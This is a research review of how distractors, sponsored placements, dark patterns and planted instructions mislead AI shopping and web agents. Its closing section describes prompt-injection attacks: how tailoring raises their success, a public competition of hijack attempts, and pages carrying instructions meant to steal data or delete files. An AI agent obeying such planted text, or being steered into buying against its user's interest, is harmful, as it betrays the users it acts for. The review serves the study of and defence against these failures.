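A higher rating added between 34 and 81 points for 14 of the 17 models. Few of these large effects are clearly errors, because the user had stated no preferences and a high rating is a sensible reason to choose a product. GPT-4.1 Nano's strong preference for whichever product appeared first is harder to defend, because the order is unrelated to quality. The added sentences had their largest effects when price and rating were equal, which is when choosing a different product is least likely to leave the user much worse off.

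Stating the user's preference greatly reduced the influence of other features. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user highly valued them, the models followed them almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such sentences in money. A model chose between two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, one of which had an added sentence. The researchers then raised that product's price in steps. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium at which the model chose the product no more than half the time.

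For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The price-equivalent was 19.8% for "Recommended by audio experts" and 1.6% for "Only a few left in stock". At equal prices, GPT-4o still chose the product with the low-stock message 95% of the time, so the message would have looked powerful in a test that never varied the price. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller sentence had a price-equivalent of 1.8%.

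A premium of this kind isn't necessarily an error, because a product that many people have bought may be a safer choice. Buecheler and colleagues say that their measure doesn't by itself show irrational bias. But GPT-4o also accepted a 22.3% premium for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over ones described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Those sentences report the same fact, so the premium seems to come from the wording alone. Llama 3.3 70B accepted no premium for it. Most of the models are old by now, and the exact percentages may not apply to other products because each category had only six pairs.

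### The label and the place

A sponsored listing usually comes with both a label and a prominent position. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, separated the two effects by showing agents pages of eight products and randomly changing the positions, labels, prices and ratings. They then estimated a number *β* for each feature, which says how much it changes the odds that the agent picks a product:

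new odds = old odds × *e*^*β*

For Claude Sonnet 4, a "Sponsored" label (*β* = −0.135) lowers a 10% chance of selection to 8.9%. Being in the top row instead of the bottom row has a larger effect (*β* = 1.224), so the same product would rise from 10% to about 25% if it moved from the bottom row to the top and gained the label. The same change would raise it to about 20% for GPT-4.1, but only 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) also found that agents favour the first few items on a page and items with larger cards or a strongly contrasting background.

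Li and colleagues show that promotion can lead agents to buy worse products even when the user's preferences do rank them. Across five models and 52 tasks, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the promoting ones. They bought promoted products in 1.3% of attempts in the neutral shops and 62.8% in the promoting ones, so most of the errors in the promoting shops were in the shop's favour.

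The shops used eight methods of promotion at once. The researchers also tested each one separately on GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort:

| What the shop did | Best product bought (of 60 attempts) |
|---|---|
| No promotion | 60 |
| Put favoured products in sponsored places | 38 |
| Ranked favoured products higher | 45 |
| Showed the full price only on the product page | 50 |
| Preselected extras or upgrades | 54 |
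| Showed discounts and reference prices | 56 |
| Made some choices take more steps | 57 |
| Gave favoured products badges and prominent reviews | 58 |
| Showed low-stock or popularity messages | 59 |
| All eight | 31 |

The two methods that control what the agent sees first did the most damage. Each of the last four methods, tested alone, reduced purchases by one to four, which could be chance. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Agents had already opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts but had never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Being easier to find can't explain such a large increase in purchases, so the position must also have affected how the agents judged the product or when they stopped looking.

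More reasoning helped in the ordinary shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts despite all eight promotion methods. But in a shop with 2,112 products, the same model's rate fell from 90% without promotion to 0% with it. In all 50 attempts with promotion, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results.

Telling the model to search widely and check before buying raised the rate from zero to only 13.3%. A more structured method raised it to 80%. In that method, the model first wrote down the user's requirements and preferences in a fixed format, and it could use a tool before buying to check whether it had compared enough products. These two percentages each come from only 15 attempts, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

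The experiment was a deliberate stress test in which the promoted products never included the best one. Real shops sometimes promote exactly what the user wants, so the 61-point drop doesn't estimate how often agents make bad purchases there.

### Near-identical and inferior options

Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated, and recorded how often the models failed to pick it. A model choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

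| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One listing rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some models treated all eight listings as the same. Others noticed the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or said they preferred the "standard" price. The newer models made far fewer mistakes on price, and missing a 1% discount costs the user little.

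Lookalikes in real catalogues can differ in ways that matter more, such as size or quantity. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) found that shopping agents' wrong picks were typically near misses, such as a set of memory modules instead of a single module with the same total capacity. In *RPTune* (2026), 8.1% of a catalogue-search system's errors were the right product in the wrong variant. For a merchant that sold most products in several pack sizes, the figure was 27.2%. Neither study removed the lookalikes to see how many errors would disappear.

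Li and colleagues' results from shops without promotions suggest that strong agents can cope with many near misses. Each shop contained products that beat the best one on some preference but broke a requirement, and products that met every requirement but were worse than the best one on some preference. GPT-5.6 Sol still bought the best product in all 60 attempts.

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options a model picks. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option on a list. The tasks were to classify short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, so every item had a correct answer. On the banking questions, adding an unrelated or similar third option changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong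 answer changed it in 15%. Accuracy across the tasks was 85.5% before the additions and 85.3% to 86.1% after, because corrections offset new errors. Accuracy dropped noticeably only with a very long list, falling from 85.3% to 81.4% with 255 options, most of them unrelated.

An unattractive option can also change what an agent picks, which psychologists call the decoy effect. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travellers rarely chose an added toll road that was slower and more expensive than another toll road, but adding it led more of them to choose the better one. There seems to be no equally direct test with shopping agents.

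Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, studied lookalikes with a mathematical model and tested no agents. They assume that an agent buying on someone's behalf always picks the best product, which the experiments with real models contradict. In their model, the person makes the mistake. Some shoppers who would choose a high-quality product over a low-quality one switch to a middle-quality product when that is the alternative, because the smaller difference in quality makes the difference in price stand out more. This can happen even when the best product has become cheaper and would still suit them better. An assistant that ranks every product correctly can therefore leave its user worse off by showing the wrong alternative next to the best one.

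### Where selling becomes manipulation

Li and colleagues allow a shop to choose what to show first and what to emphasise, but every fact must be true and available before purchase. They exclude invented reviews and former prices, false low-stock messages, and items the shop adds to the cart by itself. Showing a low price first and the full price later can still mislead a buyer even when both figures are correct, and regulators restrict the practice for that reason.

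Sellers can also write for the agent instead of the person. Allouah and colleagues asked a model to rewrite product descriptions to appeal more to AI buyers, without inventing features. In about a quarter of cases, the product's share of purchases changed significantly, with gains of 9 to 24 percentage points. Writing a clearer description is ordinary selling and may help the agent choose well. Rewriting comes closer to manipulation when the seller chooses wording to exploit a known weakness of a particular model, such as GPT-4o's preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it".

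*Ads for Agents* (2026) examined MCP servers that put advertisements in the results they return to agents, and found that 42.2% of the advertisements had no disclosure information. An agent can identify an advertisement only from the tool's response, so it can't discount undisclosed advertisements the way the agents in Allouah and colleagues' experiment discounted products with a "Sponsored" label.

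## Why does irrelevant material mislead a model, and can it learn to ignore it?

Irrelevant material draws some of a model's attention away from the request and makes the model more likely to repeat or reason about things that don't matter. Researchers have confirmed parts of this account by intervening inside small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Training has made small models more resistant to irrelevant material, but not immune to it.

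### A toy calculation of attention

A language model moves information between parts of its context through *attention*. Small open models have roughly a thousand attention heads. Each head gives every token in the context a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item *i* = *e*^*s*ᵢ / (sum of *e*^*s*ⱼ over all items *j*)

The head then passes on a mixture of the items' contents in these proportions.

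In a toy example that doesn't describe any real model, each tool in a list is one item, and the right tool scores 5 points above each of *N* unrelated tools. The right tool's weight is then *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *N*), where *e*⁵ is about 148.

| Other tools in the list | Weight of the right tool |
|---|---|
| 15 unrelated | 0.91 |
| 640 unrelated | 0.19 |
| One lookalike with the same score as the right tool | 0.50 |

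One perfect lookalike takes half the weight, which would otherwise require about 148 unrelated tools.

Real models don't necessarily behave like this. The gap of 5 is arbitrary, and with a gap of 10 the right tool would keep 97% of the weight among 640 unrelated ones. A model can also choose correctly when the right tool's weight is low. At 0.19, that tool still has 148 times the weight of any other, and the rest is spread over tools that have nothing in common. Later layers can pick out the strongest signal. When Li, Song and colleagues lengthened a real list from 15 tools to 640, Qwen3.6-Plus's accuracy fell far less steeply than the right tool's weight does in the toy example.

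Diluted attention doesn't seem to be the main problem, since sharpening it helps little. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested 15 models on a memory task that used sequences of letters. Making the three most important attention heads focus more on their top-scoring items barely improved performance. Removing the distractors' content from the model's internal state helped more. Sharpening also does nothing in the toy calculation when a lookalike's score equals the relevant item's, because sharpening multiplies the gap between the scores, which is zero.

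### Attention as symptom or cause

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant statistics added, such as a probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model's attention to the irrelevant text was much higher when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

This is a correlation in one small model. Attention to the statistics may have caused the errors, but a model that is already going wrong might also attend to them more. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the answers change.

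Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, did so. They had small open models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", and put other text in front. A model gives every possible next word a score, and these are the changes in the score for "Berlin" in their main example:

| Text in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
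| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

When the score for "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds against any word whose score stays the same drop to a tenth of what they were. In this example, a remark about computers lowered the score almost as much as a false statement about Germany. The sentence about France was also unnecessary, but it helped, presumably by showing what sort of answer to give.

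The simplest explanation, that the model copies words from the irrelevant sentence, accounts for only part of the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes this tendency as *contextual entrainment*. A word that has appeared in the context becomes more likely in the output, even if the word is random. This explains why the score of "computers" rises, but not why the score of "Berlin" falls.

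Kukreja and colleagues traced part of that fall to a small set of attention heads. These heads attend to the question and the start of the text, but when the extra sentence is present, they shift some attention to it. The information they take from that sentence promotes words related to computers and hardly reduces support for "Berlin". The answer loses support mainly because the heads now carry over less information from the question.

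Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten of these heads, 1% of the total, from attending to the added context. Blocking also strengthens whatever a head still attends to, so if 40% of its weight was on irrelevant text, the other weights are multiplied by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions and tested the effect of blocking them on four other sets: two of arithmetic problems, one of encyclopedia questions and one of medical questions. On average, blocking restored 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also fetch useful evidence, restored only 31%.

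So these heads cause part of the harm, at least in the four models tested, which had about seven billion parameters each. None of the four had been trained to act as an assistant. The method is limited as a remedy because somebody has to specify which part of the input is the context to block, and the method can't tell a useless paragraph from a useful one.

### Length or content?

Early studies suggested that clutter was very harmful. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, repeated that kind of test on LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. The model answered 43.2% of questions correctly with one useful passage, and 22% to 27% after they added nine unhelpful ones. Changing the useful passage's position changed accuracy by only about four percentage points.

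Adding nine passages to a prompt changes its length as well as its content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* attributes the drop in performance to length itself, but its results include exceptions, such as a Gemini model that improved by 8.6% on one set of arithmetic problems when they came with 30,000 extra tokens.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* approached the problem from the other side, by shortening long inputs for newer models. One of its tests, BABILong, scatters a few facts about people and objects through passages from books. The paper cut each input to a quarter of its length, either by removing only the book text or by removing the middle regardless of content:

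| Model | Full input | Only book text removed | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

The two weaker models gained about ten points when they had less irrelevant text. The changes for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. On a second test, which involves following links in a network, removing irrelevant links did not significantly improve any model's score.

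The paper attributes this to the stronger models already being at their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus 4.7, which still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On questions that require two facts, Opus 4.7 scored 90% with no book text, 40% with about 32,000 tokens of it, and 35% after that text was cut to a quarter. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, but the drop from 90% is large and suggests that the remaining 8,000 or so tokens were enough to lower accuracy. A test that removes most of the clutter can therefore show no benefit even when the clutter is harmful.

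The content of distractors matters as well as their length. Lee and colleagues kept the total length constant and found that a mixture of different kinds of distractors did more harm than any single kind. They also found that models reasoned for longer when a distractor resembled the question, but not when it was only long. Both results agree with Liu's experiment on secret codes, in which competing statements did far more damage than filler.

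Even for small models, the number of irrelevant items can be a poor predictor of harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules added. Most stayed accurate with 32 of these rules, and at least three still answered everything correctly with 128. But a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

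An average can hide the effect of clutter if it makes some answers worse and others better. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without the gibberish and 20 with it, and worked out the change in accuracy, Δᵢ, for each question *i*. Their measure of instability ignores the direction of the change:

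instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ*ₙ*|) / *n*

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on one question and rises from 40% to 60% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 20 points.

These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after subtracting an estimate of the random variation between answers:

| Model | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Loss on the worst-affected tenth (points) |
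|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four exams, but its accuracy fell by 10 points on the most affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions.

These results are hard to explain by dilution alone, because dilution should only lower accuracy, and the gibberish raised it on many questions. As few as ten tokens had a noticeable effect. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with no correlation on average. The extra text seems to change how the model arrives at its answer, which matters when the model was already unsure. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but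 not in which direction.

Gains and losses cancel out in an exam average, but they may not for an agent, because one wrong action can spoil a task and a luckier action elsewhere won't repair it. The tests used single questions with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so they don't show how often irrelevant material would change an agent's actions.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in these experiments. There seem to be no comparable tests yet of the models released in autumn 2026.

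### NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues' attention measurements are part of a larger study that uses a benchmark called NoisyBench. The benchmark combines 11 existing datasets: three on answering questions from documents, three on reasoning, three on social bias and attitudes such as self-preservation, and two on using tools in customer service. Each of its 2,766 questions has a clean version and three cluttered versions, one with random documents, one with random chat histories and one with lookalike distractors. A language model wrote the lookalikes for most datasets, with instructions to make them sound relevant without changing the correct answer.

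Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the two tool datasets were:

| Task | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Airline customer service | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

The retail scores are all multiples of 1/115, so they probably come from 115 tasks. If so, random documents reduced the number of completed tasks by five, which could be chance. Random chats reduced it by 40 and lookalikes by 57, drops too large to be chance. The airline scores don't show this pattern, and lookalikes did the least harm there.

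Another reason for caution about the tool results is that a second language model plays the customer in these tasks, following a written brief. Lee and colleagues' printed example of a lookalike, for an airline task, reads like an extension of that brief. It tells "you" about your frequent-flyer status and a promotion you may have confused with another. If the simulated customer reads this text, some of the failures may come from the customer getting confused rather than the agent getting distracted.

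Lee and colleagues also conclude that random, harmless text is enough to cause "misalignment". Their evidence includes Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, where the right answer is often that the text doesn't contain enough information. But that drop occurred with lookalike distractors. The model scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats.

### Where the 80% drop comes from

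NoisyBench's most striking result is an 80.6% drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, when it faced lookalikes. The size of this figure depends heavily on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores with a *harmonic mean*:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₁)

Very low scores dominate the harmonic mean because their reciprocals are large. With lookalikes, the model scored 0.8 on retail tasks. The reciprocal of that score is 1.25, which is 72% of the sum of all 11 reciprocals, 1.74. The harmonic mean falls from 32.4 to 6.3. If the model had scored 1.6 on retail tasks, a difference of about one task, the harmonic mean would have fallen to 9.8, a 70% drop.

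With an ordinary mean, the same scores fall from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. The table gives the relative drops for all seven models, recalculated with ordinary means, next to the published figure for lookalikes:

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalikes | Lookalikes, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 17% | 26% | 35% |
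| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 19% | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14% | 15% | 36% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% | 23% | 45% | 81% |

A harmonic mean is defensible if a system has to be good at everything, since one low score pulls it down sharply. But it is a poor measure of how much clutter reduces performance. Even without it, lookalikes still hurt every model the most, and random text still lowers each model's performance somewhat.

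### Longer reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help them dismiss a distractor, or give them more opportunities to use it.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found the second effect in older models. On simple questions with distracting numbers, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with minimal reasoning but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less. Lee and colleagues also found the effect on NoisyBench when they generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With lookalikes, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they examined.

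Sorting answers by length doesn't show that length caused the errors. All five answers respond to the same question, so its difficulty can't explain the difference, but a model that has made a mistake may write more because it is stuck. *Inverse Scaling* provides better evidence that length causes errors, because in one set-up the researchers controlled the length and Claude Opus 4's accuracy still declined.

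Zhang and colleagues varied how much newer models reasoned and found that some reasoning helped. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from none to low sharply reduced its instability. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. Raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce that loss further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

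These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues used gibberish, which gives the model nothing to reason about, and many of the errors that reasoning removed were calculation mistakes. But a lookalike gives the model plausible material to work into its argument. The studies also cover different ranges of reasoning, and going from none to a little is different from going from a lot to even more.

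Results with images suggest that a model can be distracted without reasoning at length. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), irrelevant text in the prompt made models reason for longer and answer less accurately. Distractors in the picture also lowered accuracy but had little effect on how long the models reasoned. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL kept 92.1% of its accuracy when the researchers added irrelevant visual cues, while versions trained to reason kept 84.4% to 90.3%.

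### From one mistake to a failed task

An agent faces distractors repeatedly. If each of 30 steps has an independent 2% chance of derailing the agent, and it can't recover from a derailment, it finishes about 55% of its tasks (0.98³⁰).

Recovery makes a large difference. An agent that recovers from four out of five derailments has a 0.4% chance at each step of one it doesn't recover from, and it finishes 89% of its tasks.

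The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose the same average of 2% comes from a tenth of the tasks, where the chance is 20% per step, and the other tasks contain nothing distracting. The agent then fails almost all of the cluttered tasks and completes the rest, so it succeeds on about 90% of tasks even if it never recovers from a mistake. One mistake can also make another more likely, because the page or file that the agent opened in error stays in its context.

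Lee and colleagues compared reasoning models with agents that were built on the same models and could call tools such as document search and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse with each kind of clutter. The comparison doesn't show which part of the agent loop caused this reversal. They suggest that the agents trusted tool results too readily, carried early wrong guesses into later steps and searched again based on contaminated context, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

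Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested agents with 24 models or model versions and report that success fell by an average of 20.8%. Irrelevant material accounts for only part of this fall. The user-side tests also include ambiguous and contradictory instructions, changes of topic, and requests that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge, and the tool-side tests include crashes and missing, wrong or misleading data. Only two of the ten categories, redundant information from the user and redundant information from tools, clearly consist of material the task doesn't need. Redundant tool output was among the milder problems, while tools that failed to run did the most damage.

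The 20.8% also reflects deliberately harmful disturbances, not the ones an agent would ordinarily meet. A language model generated them, and the researchers tuned its instructions to hurt a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

For most models, disturbances in the middle of a task did more harm than early or late ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it acts confidently on whatever has accumulated in its context.

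They also conclude that models that reason first are generally less robust, but their scores give this limited support. They tested seven models with reasoning both on and off. On one set of customer-service tasks with faulty tools, five of them lost a smaller share of their success with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 0.73 to 0.57 with reasoning and from 0.71 to 0.48 without it.

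### Can training teach a model to ignore clutter?

Removing clutter beforehand helps only if someone can recognise it, so a model that could ignore it would be more useful. Lee and colleagues tried several ways to produce one:

- *Prompting* told the model how to find and use the relevant parts of a long input.
- *Fine-tuning* trained it to imitate correct answers to cluttered questions, along with the reference material behind them.
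- *Reinforcement learning* let it try different answers and rewarded the correct ones.
- *Rationale-aware reward* added a second reward to reinforcement learning. The model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked passage of its reasoning, and another model checked this against the known useful source.

The second reward addresses a weakness of the first. A model can misread its context and still get the right answer from memory or by luck, and a reward for the answer alone reinforces the misreading.

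These are the ordinary means of the 11 scores, recalculated from the results for each dataset:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, random documents | Qwen3-4B, lookalikes | DeepSeek 8B, random documents | DeepSeek 8B, lookalikes | Qwen3-30B, random documents | Qwen3-30B, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 26.8 | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 46.6 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
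| Fine-tuning | 31.9 | 25.2 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 47.7 | 40.8 | 42.6 | 39.7 | 53.3 | 50.8 |
| Reward for the answer and the useful material | 51.0 | 42.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 54.6 | 52.7 |

One published average is wrong and needs recalculating. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 for the combined reward, a gain of 55% over the untrained model. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.6, which makes the gain 25%. Using arithmetic means instead, the gain is 9%.

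The choice of average can change whether fine-tuning appears to help. Fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek 8B's harmonic mean with random documents by 23%, because its retail score fell from 1.7 to 1.1, but raised its ordinary mean by 14%.

By either average, rewarding the model for identifying useful material worked better than rewarding only the answer, for all three models and all three kinds of clutter. The advantage was small by the ordinary average, between 0.3 and 3.7 points, but its consistency makes it credible. The skill also carried over from training prompts of at most 4,096 tokens to the benchmark, where most distractors have more than 12,000.

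Fine-tuning usually made performance worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting earlier skills. This result reflects their training data and settings, and different ones might work better.

It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from resisting clutter. The trained models also did better on the clean questions, so part of the gain is probably general skill. The study's baselines are also inconsistent. With lookalikes, the untrained Qwen3-30B has an ordinary mean of 40.5 in the main results but 50.3 in the training results, an unexplained gap about four times the gain from training.

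Larger models aren't a complete solution either. Lee and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 and found that resistance to distraction grew with size but levelled off: the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had almost the same results.

Some ordinary training may make models less resistant to irrelevant material. Zhang and colleagues tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. To become an assistant, the model first learns to imitate good answers and then learns which answers people prefer. Both stages made it less stable. Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern. Its assistant version scored 78.5% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.5% for the base version, but gibberish lowered the assistant version's score by 40.7 points on its worst-affected questions, compared with 24.5 points for the base version.

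## How does a benign distractor differ from an injection attack?

An injection attack comes from an adversary and a benign distractor doesn't, even if the two look the same on the screen. The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying until something works, and because some defences against attacks don't help with benign distractors.

### Intent, adaptation, instructions and gain

Benign distractors and attacks usually differ on four points: whether somebody intends the harm, whether the content is adapted to the agent, whether it contains instructions for the agent, and whether anybody gains when the agent goes wrong. Here are five common cases:

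| | Does someone intend the harm? | Adapted to the agent? | Instructions for the agent? | Who gains if the agent goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | No | No | No | Usually nobody |
| Ordinary advertisement | No | No | No, "Book now!" is meant for people | The advertiser, if the agent buys |
| Manipulative interface | Yes, towards human visitors | Usually not | Rarely | The site's owner |
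| Planted lookalike element | Yes | Usually | No | The attacker |
| Planted instruction | Yes | Often | Yes | The attacker |

A website may gain something when an agent clicks "Accept all", but it gains nothing from an agent that gets stuck on the banner.

Attackers can make planted instructions much more effective by tailoring them to the agent's task. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), light tailoring raised their success 5.6-fold in one simulated application and 2.5-fold in another, though the samples were small. Benign content can also fit the task closely, but only by coincidence, as when a page lists another hotel in Porto for the same nights.

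The presence of instructions on a web page is a poor guide to whether the writer meant harm. In April 2026, Google described a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion web pages but leave out most social media. Most of the text that matched a simple search came from harmless material, such as research papers and security articles about injection attacks. Of the instructions addressed to AI systems, many were pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and this malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

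A security article that quotes an attack contains an instruction, but it is a benign distractor for an agent researching something else. Outdated instruction files in software projects are similar, because people wrote them to help.

Some definitions of prompt injection don't require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports on the 2026 risk list from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A count of prompt injections under that definition could include accidents.

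### Interfaces designed to manipulate people

Manipulative interfaces, or *dark patterns*, are the hardest case to classify. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) defines them as deceptive, intentional and built into the interface. An example is a flower shop that preselects premium shipping and relies on customers not to notice. Dark patterns differ from clumsy design, which isn't meant to mislead, and from ordinary advertising, which law and convention restrict from deceiving people. But the shop designed the trick for human customers, so an agent that falls for it isn't the victim of an injection attack in the usual sense.

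Cuvin and colleagues built 600 web tasks, each with two versions, one containing a dark pattern and one without it. On the versions without dark patterns, six agents completed at least 98.7% of their attempts and never produced the unwanted outcome. With the dark patterns, they produced it in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for people. The results were similar on 100 tasks from saved copies of real websites, where the rates were 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people.

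Agents did especially badly with claims about what other customers were doing, such as "X people viewing this item", which worked on people 17.7% of the time and on the agents 60.0% to 94.1% of the time. *SusBench* (2025), which added dark patterns to 55 real consumer websites, found agents and people more alike. Both were most susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted the more obvious kinds.

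### Average and worst case

Here is a toy example. Suppose that 50 versions of a pop-up each have an independent 2% chance of derailing an agent. A website that happens to show one of them derails the agent 2% of the time. An adversary who can try all 50 succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

How useful that success is depends on where the 2% comes from. If the agent slips at random on any version, the version that worked has only a 2% chance of working on the next agent. But perhaps 2% of versions contain something that misleads the agent every time. An adversary could then find such a version in private and use it on many people. The average success rate is 2% in both cases, so researchers have to run the same version repeatedly to tell the two cases apart.

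Attackers who keep trying can succeed even if most attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. Only 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but some succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker making 139 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which made the attacks easier than they would often be in practice.

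Nobody selects ordinary clutter for its effect on agents, but agents encounter it far more often than injection attacks. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month and clutter derails 2% of them, or 200 tasks. If a hostile page appears in ten tasks and works every time, it adds only ten failures. But the 200 failures may be mostly wasted searches and wrong bookings, while each of the ten could be a stolen password. To decide which problem deserves more attention, the company would need to know how many failures each one causes and how much harm those failures do.

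### Harmless content chosen to mislead

Ma and colleagues also tested an adversarial version of their pop-ups, in which the attacker knew the user's goal and could change the page. They compared it with ordinary pop-ups that had two buttons:

| Pop-up | GPT-4o, distracted actions | GLM-4v, distracted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 60% |
| Adversarial, three versions | 33% to 40% | 58% to 71% |

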